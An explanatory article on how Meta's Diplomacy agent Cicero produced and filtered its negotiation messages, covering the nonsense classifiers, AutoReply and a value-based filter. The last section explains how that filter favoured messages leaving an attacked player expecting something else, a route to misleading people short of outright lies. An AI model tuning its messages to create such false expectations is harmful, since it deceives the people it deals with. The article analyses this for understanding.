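# How Meta's Cicero filtered its messages in Diplomacy, and whether that made it honest

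## Diplomacy, Cicero and the place of the filters

Cicero is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before every move. Meta's researchers entered it anonymously in an online league in 2022 and published the results in the journal *Science* the same year. Cicero used a language model to write its own messages to the human players in English. Before it sent a message, automatic filters discarded some of the candidates. The filters were meant to keep Cicero from writing nonsense, contradicting its own plans or revealing those plans to an enemy. They also bear on the continuing dispute over the team's description of Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful".

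### The game

The board is a map of Europe shortly before the First World War. Each player runs one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and moves armies and fleets from region to region. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. According to the official rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), chance plays a part only when the players draw their powers. Players talk for a fixed time, then secretly write an order for each of their units, and all reveal their orders at the same moment.

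Every unit has the same strength, so a lone army can't dislodge another lone army. It needs support from a neighboring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack, and the attack then wins by two to one. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and most of the talk between players is about arranging this support. A support order must name the exact move it supports, so two allies who misunderstand each other by a single province waste their turn.

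Players don't have to keep their promises. In an example from the rulebook, Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will leave. Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. Russia has lied and ordered its army to stay, so the German army can't leave Berlin and the fleet can't enter it.

Several features of the game reward deception. Only one player can win outright, so any alliance may have to end, and the ally who ends it gains most if the other suspects nothing until the orders are revealed. Because the talks are private, a player can promise the same province to two neighbors. Renegade Game Studios, the current publisher, calls lying part of the game in its quick-start rules but warns that habitual liars run out of willing allies.

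Everyone expects lying in Diplomacy, but most messages are not lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiation, sorted the lies in twelve human games whose players had labeled their own messages, and found that deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of the total. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues had people play against Cicero and used a broader definition of lying that included hedging about alliances. The human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies.

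### One message, from plan to sending

Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes four steps in producing a message: predict what everyone will do, plan, write several candidates, and filter them. The fullest account is *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), a *Science* paper with a long supplement. The paper's diagram of the system follows an exchange in which Cicero, playing Austria, has proposed an alliance to Italy and asked for support into Bohemia. Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return.

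To reply, Cicero first estimates what each player is likely to order, using a dialogue-conditional action model that predicts players' moves from the board and the conversation so far. A planning method called piKL then revises those estimates toward moves that benefit the player who makes them and are still close to the way people play. This process produces one set of orders for Cicero itself.

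The planner also picks the orders that Cicero would like Italy to give. It considers only moves that Italy might plausibly play and that a human in Cicero's position might plausibly mention at this point in the conversation. To count as plausible in either sense, a move must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. From these moves, the planner picks the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score, meaning its predicted share of the game's points.

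The two sets of orders together form the intent. In the example, Austria's army is to move from Vienna to Bohemia with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia. The intent also includes a short forecast of both players' moves on the following turn.

The intent then goes to the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta's team started with a model trained on internet text and trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy.net. To write to Italy, the model receives the conversation, the board, the recent orders and the intent, all as text, and produces several candidate messages. The filters reject some of them, and Cicero sends one of the rest. In the diagram, the message sent accepts Italy's request and promises that Serbia will support Greece into Bulgaria. Cicero makes a new plan whenever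 it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

"Conditioning" here means giving the model the intent as an input. In the paper's notation, the model learns the probability of a message *y* given the context *x* and the intent *z*, so changing *z* changes what the model is likely to write. Bakhtin and colleagues show this with a single position in which Cicero plays England. The model asks France for support when the plan is to take Belgium with French help, and offers support when the plan is to help France into Belgium.

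For this to work, the training data had to include intents, but records of human games contain only the orders that players finally gave. Those orders can differ from what a message proposed, either because the sender was lying or because they later changed their mind. The team therefore defined a message's intent as the moves that sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped at that point, and trained a separate model to infer them.

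The team used two methods to make the inferred moves match the messages more closely. First, it dropped the 5% of turns in which players were most likely to have lied about their orders, using a dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. Second, when it labeled a message, it added artificial replies in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders under discussion. On 194 messages that the team labeled by hand, the inferred moves included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version of the method.

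Suppose a human player promised to leave Burgundy and then stayed. The labeling is meant to attach "leaves Burgundy" to that message, because that is what the words conveyed. The dialogue model could therefore learn from lies as it would from honest messages, since both were paired with the moves they described. During a game, Cicero's half of the intent was always the move it planned to make at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice maximizes Cicero's honesty, but that a model that writes from the real plan may reveal it.

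### Why conditioning was not enough

Given all this machinery, one might expect the messages to come out right. Mostly they did. Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations, before any filtering:

| Information the model received | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
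| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, game state and intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The intent helped most in making messages agree with Cicero's plan. But about one message in eight still conflicted with the state of the game, and about one in fourteen conflicted with the plan.

These rates are rough. Both experts co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which version had written each message. They also picked the situations for being interesting, and a model probably makes more mistakes in a complicated position than when it only has to say "ok". But the situations came from human games, so the model was not building on its own earlier mistakes, which may have lowered the rates.

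Even much lower rates would have been a problem, because Cicero wrote so much. Meta AI reports an average of 130 messages per game. If the rates from the 126 situations held throughout, 16 or 17 messages per game would conflict with the board and about nine with the plan. If only one message in a hundred were faulty, and faults occurred independently, a game of 130 messages would still have a 73% chance of containing at least one faulty message.

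One bad message can do lasting damage. An ally who reads nonsense may decide to work with someone else, or may ask for an explanation, which is harder to write than the original message and can lead to more mistakes. The model also tends to imitate the recent conversation, including its own messages, so one incoherent message makes others more likely.

Some faults do not come from poor control. If Cicero plans to attack Italy and the model writes to Italy in keeping with that plan, the message may fit both the board and the intent and still be a blunder, because it warns Italy. Hostile intents also made the model's output less dependable, because people seldom announce an attack to its target and the model had few human examples to go on. More conditioning on the true plan does not solve the problem of warning the target. Preventing such warnings requires checking how the finished message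 would affect Cicero's position.

### What the filters were, and how to measure one

Meta's answer was to generate first and filter afterwards, an approach that earlier researchers had already used to keep language models from sending abuse. A filter does not rewrite anything. It accepts or rejects a candidate, and the best it can do is leave a good one standing. Cicero had the following:

- The nonsense classifiers, 16 models trained to tell real human messages from corrupted or badly generated ones.
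- The intent-correspondence filter, which rejects a message if it makes Cicero's own planned move look less likely.
- The value-based filter, which rejects messages expected to lower Cicero's score, for instance by revealing an attack.
- Lists of words and patterns that block offensive or needlessly rude language.
- Simple rules against repetition, strings of very short messages, talk of matters outside the game (time zones, say) and odd formatting.

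Bakhtin and colleagues describe the filters one by one without giving the order in which they ran. If one filter has already removed the worst candidates, the next will reject fewer, so readers cannot simply add or multiply the separate rejection rates to get a total.

The team's publications repeatedly use two measures. Recall is the share of faulty messages that a filter catches, and flag rate is the share of all messages that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold, which is the cut-off score for rejecting a message.

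In an invented example, 20 of 100 candidate messages are faulty. A filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, higher for more suspicious ones, and rejects everything above 0.5. It rejects 30 messages, of which 16 are faulty and 14 are fine. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its flag rate is 30%. Four of the 70 messages that get through are faulty, so the error rate drops from 20% to just under 6%.

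At a lower threshold of 0.3, the filter rejects 50 messages, including 19 of the faulty ones. Recall rises to 95%, and only one of the 50 remaining messages is faulty. But the filter has also rejected 31 sound messages, and these may well be the most useful ones, since a long message with a precise plan gives the filter more to flag than a bland one. A recall figure means little without the flag rate, because a filter that rejected everything would have perfect recall.

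Recall is also harder to measure than the flag rate. Anyone with a log of the candidate messages can count how many a filter rejected, so Meta could report flag rates from live games. To measure recall, a person has to read the messages and decide which were faulty, and the team did that only on much smaller sets.

### The live games

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in the league on webDiplomacy.net between August 19 and October 13, 2022. The games were fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in total. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the players did not know that a particular opponent was a machine until the study was over. One player mentioned suspecting this in a chat after a game, but the team found no message during play that suggested anyone had noticed.

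Games stopped at the end of game year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their number of supply centers. With seven players, the average share is 14.3%. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

This is strong evidence that Cicero played well, much weaker evidence that its messages were good, and weaker still that its filters were. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 24 games in which the human players knew they faced a bot, and Cicero won 20 of them. They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied what some of the copies could say, from full English to random messages taken from old games. The most useful kind of communication was worth about 0.2 supply centers more than the random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero,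 while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centers.

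## Nonsense and contradictions of the game state

In the live games, the nonsense classifiers rejected about 53% of Cicero's candidate messages, more than any other filter. They mainly targeted messages that did not match the state of the board, the fault the experts had found most often in the unfiltered model.

### What counted as nonsense

Bakhtin and colleagues had expert players judge whether each message made sense, rather than defining nonsense by a rule. Their figures count a message as nonsense if an expert marked it as not sensible. According to the supplement to their paper, the dialogue model often contradicted its earlier messages or the position on the board before filtering. It also mentioned moves that had never happened and discussed plans that nobody could carry out. Some mistakes were subtler, such as straying from the intent or proposing something strategically foolish,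 so the category overlaps with the faults that the other filters looked for.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2023), in *AutoReply*, a paper written mostly by members of the Cicero team, sorted nonsense into types and gave an example of each. The examples come from games that a related set of chatbots played among themselves:

- England offers Germany support into Sweden from Norway, but England can't give that support.
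- Russia asks whether Germany is moving in from Norway or from the Barents Sea, where Germany has no unit.
- Russia tells Italy that it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance. Italy already holds Marseilles.
- Germany explains that moving a fleet to Helgoland Bight will let it take Belgium, which it won't.
- Austria apologizes because the webpage keeps sending duplicate messages, although Austria has sent no duplicates.

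All of these are passable English. A reader who couldn't see the map would have no reason to object to the first four, so a check on grammar or fluency would let them through. To spot the fault, a reader has to know where the units are and often what the players said earlier, and in this collection about 140 messages came before the average message to be judged. (For the last kind, invented events outside the game, Cicero also had simple word-list rules.)

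A message can be false without being nonsense in this sense. If Cicero promised to leave Burgundy, could legally do so, and then stayed, an expert comparing the promise with the board would probably mark it as sensible.

### Making faulty messages to learn from

A classifier of this kind needs a great many examples of good and bad messages. The team's experts labeled 3,267 messages in total, of which 658 were nonsense. That was enough to adjust and test a filter but very little for training one on a game this complicated. Good examples were plentiful, since the team had nearly 13 million messages written by people. It therefore produced the bad examples itself, by damaging human messages or by having a poorly informed model write replacements. The paper calls the results counterfactual messages. There were seven methods (the Paris example and the opening words about the English Channel are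 the paper's, and the other examples are only illustrations):

- Swapped names. A program replaced a power, a place or a place's abbreviation with another of the same type. "Move to Paris this turn" became "Move to Picardy this turn."
- Deleted dialogue. The program left the message alone and removed one to three earlier messages from the conversation. If Italy asks for support into Greece and Austria answers "Sure, from Serbia", deleting Italy's question leaves an answer to nothing.
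- Masked text refilled by a weak model. The program blanked out runs of one to three words until half the message was gone, and a language model filled the gaps. The team calls this model weak because it saw neither the conversation nor the board. "I'll support Munich to Burgundy if you leave the Channel" might come back as "I'll support Munich to Tyrolia if you take the Channel."
- Weak generations. Another weak model wrote a whole message after reading only 128 tokens of conversation (a token is a word or part of one) and nothing about the board. The real dialogue model could read 2,048 tokens. The weak model might offer Turkey the help of a fleet that had been sunk two years before.
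- False justifications. The team collected human messages up to a phrase such as "because" or "so that" and had the weak model finish them. "I moved to the English Channel because..." might end with "I needed to protect Vienna", which is nowhere near the Channel.
- Wrong numbers. The dialogue model was prone to miscount armies and territories by one or two. Few human messages contain numbers, so a general classifier had little chance to learn about this fault. The team trained the gap-filling model further on messages containing the numbers 2 to 18 and used it to produce fakes such as "you have six centers" for a player with five.
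- Wrong negations. The same procedure, applied to messages with words like "can't" and "won't", could turn "I can't reach Sweden" into "I can reach Sweden."

A weak gap-filler is better than random word swaps because its mistakes are plausible. It imitates how Diplomacy players write without tracking what is happening in the current game, roughly like a dialogue model whose messages no longer match the board.

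Both the "good" and "bad" labels contain errors. Some of the "bad" examples were fine, because moving to Picardy may be just as possible as moving to Paris, and a gap-filler sometimes restores the original meaning. Human players also blunder, forget where their fleets are and lie, and the messages in which they did so were labeled "good". The classifiers therefore learned to judge whether a message looked like something a person would have written in that position. That is a reasonable proxy for making sense but a poor one for telling the truth, because the "good" examples included convincing human lies.

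None of the seven methods was designed to produce a message that reverses something the same player said earlier. The negation method comes closest, and a refilled message will sometimes contradict the conversation by accident. Cicero did contradict itself, for example about a move to Venice in a test game against one of the researchers.

### Sixteen classifiers and one vote to reject

The team trained 16 classifiers on these examples. Each began as a language model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue, and the team added a final layer with two outputs, one for human text and one for corrupted text. Each classifier takes a candidate message and some information about the game, and returns a probability that the message is corrupted.

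The classifiers differed in their training fakes, random starting conditions and inputs. The three name-swap classifiers and the one for weak generations took up to 512 tokens of messages and the current board. The other 12 took up to 2,048 tokens and also received recent orders and the intent. Most of these 12 received two movement turns of past orders, but one received four. Two received the messages without the speakers' names, and one classified the candidate message from the board, the orders and the intent, without the conversation.

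Because 12 of the classifiers took the intent as input, they could in principle also detect messages that departed from Cicero's plan. In the training data, the intent came from the human message, so a corrupted message would often not match the intent paired with it. The ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) may therefore have caught some of the messages that the intent-correspondence filter was meant to catch.

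Each classifier *k*, from 1 to 16, assigns a message a probability *p*<sub>k</sub> of being nonsense and has its own threshold *t*<sub>k</sub>. The ensemble rejects the message if *p*<sub>k</sub> > *t*<sub>k</sub> for any *k*, however low the other classifiers' probabilities are.

This rule raises recall, because a faulty message gets through only if every classifier misses it, but it also increases false alarms. If each of 16 classifiers independently rejected 3% of sound messages, together they would reject 39% of them. The thresholds therefore matter a great deal. The team tried values in steps of 0.1 for the classifiers trained on refilled text and five values between 0.05 and 0.9 for the others. That makes more than ten trillion combinations, so the team searched them at random and compared the results on messages that experts had labeled.

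The labeled messages were also needed because a classifier's raw score is not the probability that a candidate is nonsense. A score of 0.5, for example, does not mean an even chance. The classifiers had learned to separate human messages from deliberately damaged ones, and a typical candidate from Cicero's dialogue model was neither.

Bakhtin and colleagues report how often each classifier would reject a message in the live games:

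| Faulty examples used in training | Number of classifiers | Share of messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Masked text refilled by a weak model | 8 | 9.47% to 19.71% each |
| False justifications | 1 | 18.77% |
| Weak generations | 1 | 18.08% |
| Wrong negations | 1 | 7.58% |
| Swapped names | 3 | 0.77%, 2.65% and 5.48% |
| Wrong numbers | 1 | 4.80% |
| Deleted dialogue | 1 | 1.18% |
| All together | 16 | 52.78% |

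The team says that many models contributed about equally and none dominated. That is fair for the upper rows, but the highest rejection rate is about 25 times the lowest. A classifier with a low rate may still be useful if it catches a rare fault that the others miss, and the rates also depend on where the team set each threshold. The classifier for false justifications rejected almost a fifth of all candidates, which is odd for one built to catch a narrow fault. Either a great many candidates gave reasons, or the classifier was reacting to something broader than bad reasons.

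The classifiers overlapped heavily. Their separate rejection rates add up to about 182%, but together they rejected 52.78% of candidates, an average of 3.4 votes against each rejected message. If they had voted independently, the same rates would have rejected about 86% of candidates. Some of this agreement is desirable, because several classifiers should reject an obviously garbled message. But models that start from the same network and train on similar fakes are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a sixteenth such model adds less than an independent one would. The team found that larger ensembles kept improving on smaller ones, but by less each time, and that some simpler combinations reached similar recall.

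Of the individual classifiers, those trained on larger and more varied sets of fake messages had the best recall. Those trained on swapped names had the worst, as the team expected, because a wrong name is only one of many possible errors in a message.

### How much they caught and how much they threw away

The team used three sets of expert labels. The first two came from 11 games that earlier versions of the agent played against people during development. One set, with 1,448 messages (348 of them nonsense), was used to tune the thresholds, and the other, with 362 messages (96 nonsense), was used to evaluate the result. The third set came from ten games played before the final version was ready, in the online league where Cicero later competed. It contained 1,457 messages, 214 of them nonsense.

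With the thresholds that the team chose, the filters rejected 90.2% of the nonsense messages in the tuning set (the recall) and 63.19% of all messages (the flag rate). The paper doesn't separate the rejected messages into nonsense and sensible ones. If both rates describe the same 1,448 messages, the filters rejected 314 of the 348 nonsense messages and 601 sensible ones, for a total of 915.

| Tuning set (calculated) | Nonsense | Sensible | Total |
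|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 348 | 1,100 | 1,448 |
| Rejected | 314 | 601 | 915 |
| Passed | 34 | 499 | 533 |

The filter reduces nonsense from 24% of all messages to about 6% of those that pass. It also discards 55% of the sensible messages, and the experts found nothing wrong with about two out of three of the messages it rejects.

The filtering is unimpressive at detecting nonsense, but it makes more sense given that Cicero can write another message at once. Replacing a rejected sensible message takes some computing and a few seconds, while sending a nonsense message may lose Cicero an ally. The team calculated that Cicero would have to generate 2.72 messages on average to find one that passed, since 36.81% of messages pass (1 / 0.3681 ≈ 2.72).

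That average holds only if every situation is equally hard. Suppose the filter rejects 40% of candidates in easy conversations and 86% in difficult ones, and that both are equally common. The overall flag rate is still 63%, but the average number of attempts rises to about 4.4, because the difficult conversations need about seven each. Difficult conversations are presumably the complicated ones, where an ally most wants a detailed answer and a five-minute turn leaves the least time for retries.

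The tuning figures also overstate the ensemble's performance, because the team picked thresholds that did well on the same messages. On the 362 evaluation messages, recall was 83%, meaning the ensemble caught about 80 of the 96 nonsense messages. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. The paper gives no flag rate for this set, so nobody can repeat the calculation above. Since the evaluation messages came from the same 11 games as the tuning messages, even 83% may be a little high for new games and new opponents.

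In the live games the ensemble rejected 52.78% of messages, a noticeably lower rate than in tuning. One likely reason is that the final dialogue model produced less nonsense than the development versions had. The labels from the later league games support this, with 15% nonsense compared with 24% in the tuning set. If the live rate applied to every message Cicero sent, the ensemble must have screened at least 11,000 candidates to let 5,277 through.

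Nobody labeled the live candidates, so the nonsense filters' recall on them is unknown, but numbers from the labeled sets allow a rough estimate. If 15% of the candidates were nonsense, then with 83% recall and a flag rate of 52.78%, about 5% of the messages that passed would be nonsense. If 24% were, the figure would be nearly 9%. The other filters may have removed some of that. Meta AI wrote in its announcement that the filters "ensure" that Cicero's dialogue is sensible and consistent with the game, but "reduce", which the same page uses elsewhere, is the accurate word.

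### Whether the filters favored bland messages

The 601 sensible messages that the filters removed may not be a random sample of what the dialogue model wrote, because a detailed message contains more for a filter to flag than "ok" does. Losing a random sample would matter little. But an agent whose filters consistently kept "ok" and removed the detailed messages would send very little nonsense and still be a useless ally, because the game depends on exact orders.

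Bakhtin and colleagues tested for this with two rough measures of how varied and informative messages were: their median length in characters, and the share that mentioned a number or something specific to the game, such as "fleet", "builds", "London" or "Austria". They calculated both for the messages that passed each classifier at different thresholds, and plotted them against recall.

For comparison, Meta's researchers included a simpler filter that needs no training on fake messages. It uses the dialogue model's own probabilities and rejects a message if any token falls below a fixed likelihood. Longer messages are therefore more likely to be rejected. If each token had a 1% chance of being too unlikely, a message of two tokens would fail 2% of the time and one of 40 tokens 33% of the time. The filter is also more likely to reject detailed messages, since the name of a province is harder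 to predict than "sounds good". At high recall, the messages that passed were shorter and referred to the game less.

The trained classifiers did better overall, though results varied with the fakes used in training. Most of those trained on refilled text did not affect message length at any level of recall, but two of them did at one or more levels, as did one trained on weak generations. Classifiers trained on refilled text or weak generations did not reduce references to the game. The name-swap classifiers did, because a classifier trained only on faults in names will tend to flag messages that contain names. Refilled messages match real ones better because each fake has about the same length and subject as the original, so the classifier can't succeed by preferring short texts.

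With the whole ensemble, the median length of messages in the test set fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The team concludes that the ensemble has minimal bias toward short messages.

The numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion. The median for longer messages barely changed, but the median for all messages fell four times as much. The most likely explanation is that very short messages made up a larger share of messages after filtering than before, so the filter removed them somewhat less often than longer ones. Cicero also had a separate rule against strings of very short messages, which would have partly offset this effect during games.

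Length and vocabulary are also only proxies for a message's usefulness. "Austria is strong this game" mentions a power and is reasonably long, but it commits nobody to anything. A filter could remove messages that proposed a particular set of orders without changing either measure. To rule that out, experts would have had to compare the usefulness of the sensible messages that were rejected with that of the accepted ones, and the team reports no such test for the nonsense classifiers. The evidence does show that filtering did not reduce the agent to saying "ok".

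### Playing without the filters

In the team's simulations, Cicero won less with the filters than without them.

Each match-up put one agent of one type against six of another type for 280 games, 40 as each power. The usual opponents were imitation agents, which chose both their orders and their intents by predicting what a highly rated human would do, without Cicero's planning. The team also used six copies of Cicero as opponents, but less often, because running them was expensive. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, list these average scores, where equal play would give 14.3%:

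| Version of Cicero | Against six imitation agents | Against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for these simulations | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without the nonsense classifiers | 35.8% | not reported |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| With about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Without any messages | 13.7% | not reported |

Cicero scored 3.8 points more without the filters that checked its messages for nonsense. The supplement gives margins of 1.7 and 1.8 points for the two scores. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that removing the filters helped, and better evidence that they brought no large benefit in these games.

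The team attributes this to the unfiltered agent sending more messages. In the human games used to train the imitation agents, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies. The imitation agents therefore learned to treat the number of messages as a sign of friendship, and an opponent could win them over by writing a lot. The rest of the table fits this account. Quadrupling the number of messages raised the score by 18 points, and sending none reduced it to 13.7%, while removing the intents made the messages worse but did not lower the score. When Brown and colleagues plotted scores against the number of messages sent, the count far outweighed every other property of the dialogue. They warn that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to judge changes in how an agent writes.

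Six copies of Cicero were probably harder to fool, since their planning discounts friendly talk that doesn't match a player's interests. Against them, even the version that wrote four times as much gained almost nothing. But the team reports no games against these opponents in which only the nonsense classifiers were missing. The version without intents or filters scored the same as ordinary Cicero, within the margin of error, which is consistent with the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran among copies of Cicero.

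None of these opponents reacts to nonsense the way a person does. An imitation agent doesn't lose patience when an ally offers it a fleet that doesn't exist, or start to suspect that it is talking to a machine. The team used the filters because of how such messages could affect human allies. To measure that effect, it would have had to play some league games with the filters off, and it reports none. The case for the nonsense classifiers therefore rests on the expert labels, which show that the classifiers removed most of the nonsense, and on the plausible but untested assumption that people would have minded it.

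### Judging a message by the reply it would get

The 16 classifiers required many fake messages and extra models. *AutoReply* describes a way to detect nonsense with the dialogue model alone. A model that can predict human messages can also predict how someone would reply to a candidate message. If "I don't understand your message" is a likely reply, the candidate is probably bad. In the paper's opening example, France asks Italy "are you moving to spain, spain?", confusing the player with the province.

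AutoReply resembles the Cicero team's search for probable lies in Cicero's training data, which also relied on the likelihood of a complaint. The supplement does not list AutoReply among Cicero's filters. Shi and colleagues present it as an exploration of a new approach and do not claim to have built the best detector.

In its basic form, the method takes a fixed reply *r* and a candidate message *x* and calculates P(*r* | *x*), the probability that the dialogue model would produce *r* after *x*, without generating a reply. Each reply whose probability exceeds its threshold counts as one vote that the message is nonsense, and the detector flags the message if there are enough votes. The researchers first wrote the replies by hand, such as "I don't have any units there" for impossible moves and "you just said that" for repetition.

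Handwritten replies had two weaknesses. People had to think of every kind of fault, and the obvious replies weren't very discriminating. "I don't understand" is also a natural answer to a perfectly good message that happens to be complicated. AutoReply therefore searches for replies automatically, using examples of nonsense and of good messages. It builds each reply one token at a time:

1. After each nonsense example, the dialogue model lists the likeliest next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 90% of the probability.
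2. The search keeps a token only if it appears on the lists for at least 19 nonsense examples, and of those it keeps the 15 most common. This removes replies that suit only one particular conversation.
3. Once a reply is three tokens long, the search compares its probability after nonsense with its probability after good messages, and drops it if the difference is too small. This removes all-purpose replies such as "sounds good".
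4. The search stops at six tokens.

In the paper's illustration, the search extends "I can't" to "I can't move" and "I can't support", which become more likely after an impossible proposal. It discards "I can't trust" because that reply doesn't separate bad messages from good ones. Each remaining reply then gets a threshold equal to the highest probability it had after any of the good examples used for comparison, so that none of those examples is flagged.

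To test this, experienced players labeled 5,885 messages from 13 games that chatbots had played against each other. About 12% were nonsense. The researchers set aside 588 messages for the final test, 70 of them nonsense, and compared AutoReply with the handwritten replies and with a conventional classifier trained on the same examples. They report precision (the share of flagged messages that really are nonsense), recall, and F1, a single score that combines the two and is high only when both are high. The counts in this table are calculated from their precision and recall:

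| Detector | Nonsense caught, out of 70 | Messages flagged, out of 588 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 handwritten replies | 26 | 128 | 20.3% | 26.3 |
| 2,805 AutoReply replies | 36 | 125 | 28.8% | 36.9 |
| Trained classifier | 51 | 202 | 25.2% | 37.5 |

AutoReply clearly beat the handwritten replies, catching ten more nonsense messages while flagging slightly fewer messages in total. Its F1 matched the trained classifier's, and the paper describes the two as performing on par. The trained classifier caught 15 more nonsense messages than AutoReply but flagged 77 more messages in total. That makes it the better choice for a filter like Cicero's if rejecting a candidate only means generating another.

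Shi and colleagues also suggest that AutoReply may do better than a trained classifier when examples are scarce. On impossible orders alone, with 79 training examples, AutoReply had an F1 of 27.3 and the classifier had 17.5. But the test set contained only 14 such messages, and AutoReply found three of them while the classifier found nine. AutoReply's F1 was higher because it raised five false alarms, compared with about 80 for the classifier.

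Some of the replies that worked best were ones people would be unlikely to choose. On the validation messages, the best single reply the search found was "that is an excellent idea actually", which beat the best handwritten one, "that's stupid". When the researchers kept only replies with complaint-like phrases, such as "can't" or "makes no sense", performance fell below that of the handwritten set. A reply can also be informative because of a quirk in the examples. When the search had only 50 good messages for comparison, it selected "thanks turkey", because none of those messages had been addressed to Turkey and many of the nonsense ones had.

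Another weakness of the method is that the same model writes the message and checks it. If the dialogue model gets a fleet's position wrong when writing a message, it may well repeat the error when predicting the other player's reply, and so give a complaint a low probability. The 16 classifiers share this weakness only in part. They also started from models trained on Diplomacy dialogue, but they were then trained on millions of labeled mistakes.

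The full version would have been too slow for fast games. Searching for the replies took 200 graphics processors about a day. Scoring the training and validation messages with all 2,805 replies took the same processors about an hour, or 136 processor-seconds per message. Cicero ran on eight-processor machines, where checking a single candidate would have taken around 17 seconds, and it usually had to check more than one. Using a single well-chosen reply adds only one calculation per candidate. "That is an excellent idea actually" caught half of the nonsense in the test by itself, though four out of five of the messages it flagged were sensible.

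## Messages that give the plan away

The dialogue model based its messages on Cicero's real plan, so they sometimes revealed an attack to its target. To prevent this, the value-based filter predicted how the recipient would respond to each candidate message and rejected some of those that would leave Cicero worse off.

In a recorded Stanford lecture, *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown, one of the lead authors, described a message that Cicero produced for France while playing England in preliminary testing: "We have hostile intentions towards you. You must be wiped from the board." This was followed by a request for a croissant. Brown said messages like this one motivated the filter.

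### Announcing "Rock"

Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player shouldn't honestly reveal a plan to play Rock. If both players choose at random, each wins a third of the time. A player who truthfully announces Rock and is believed will lose every time, because the opponent will play Paper.

Attacks in Diplomacy often depend on surprise. Suppose Cicero is playing Germany and plans to move an army from Munich to Burgundy with support from Ruhr. A French army in Burgundy without support would lose by two to one. If France sees the attack coming and supports that army from Paris, the sides are equal and the attack fails.

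Diplomacy, unlike Rock-Paper-Scissors, also rewards players for revealing their plans to the right people. Germany may have to tell Italy about the move to Burgundy if it wants Italian help, so a ban on discussing attacks would have made Cicero a poor ally.

The team could instead have given the dialogue model a false, friendly plan whenever it wrote to a victim, but the model would then have written lies. Brown told the Stanford audience that the best players do lie occasionally, but that Cicero couldn't judge when a lie was worth it. Its value model, the network that estimates each player's expected score, uses only the board and not the conversation. It therefore can't weigh a gain in position against the later loss of trust, so the team always gave the dialogue model Cicero's real plan. When that plan was an attack, Brown wanted Cicero to send nothing or something blander, "not an outright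 lie necessarily".

### How the filter scores a message

The filter gives each candidate an expected score in four steps:

1. It adds the candidate to the conversation, as if Cicero had already sent it.
2. The dialogue-conditional action model reads the longer conversation and produces a new anchor policy, which is a prediction of what people would do at this point.
3. piKL revises that prediction to take account of the recipient's interests.
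4. The filter calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero plays its planned orders and the recipient responds as predicted.

To balance profit against human habit, piKL gives each possible set of orders *a* a probability *π*(*a*) according to this formula:

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × *e*<sup>*Q*(*a*)/*λ*</sup>

Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability of those orders under the anchor policy, and *Q*(*a*) is the score the player can expect from them, given what the others will probably do. The larger *λ* is, the closer the prediction stays to the anchor policy and the less it favors the orders with the highest expected scores. Since each player's best orders depend on everyone else's, piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

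People differ in how closely they follow their own interests, so Cicero picks *λ* at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, then adjusts it for the position. If one set of orders is worth 0.01 more than another, the lowest value multiplies the odds of the better set by about 22,000, and the highest by only 1.03.

In the Burgundy example, suppose that after a harmless message the anchor policy gives a 20% chance that France will defend, and that defending is worth 0.01 more to France than not defending. With *λ* at 0.01, piKL multiplies the odds of defending by *e*, or about 2.7, which raises the 20% to 40%. If Cicero announces the attack instead, the anchor policy might give 70%, which piKL raises to 86%. If Cicero's expected score is 0.20 when France leaves Burgundy undefended and 0.16 when France defends it, the harmless message is worth 0.184 and the announcement 0.165. In a real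 calculation the gap would probably be wider, because France also has more to gain from defending when it expects an attack.

France's predicted response depends on what France would expect Cicero to do after the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues kept Cicero's actual plan out of that prediction because a real opponent wouldn't know it. So when Cicero is planning an attack, a message tends to score well if it leaves the victim expecting something else.

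### Why messages count only through predicted beliefs

The team could have trained a single network to predict Cicero's final score directly from the text of a message. Such a network might have failed to distinguish messages that cause good results from messages that merely accompany them. If winning players write more cheerfully, for example, it could have learned to predict higher scores for cheerful messages even if cheerfulness doesn't help players win.

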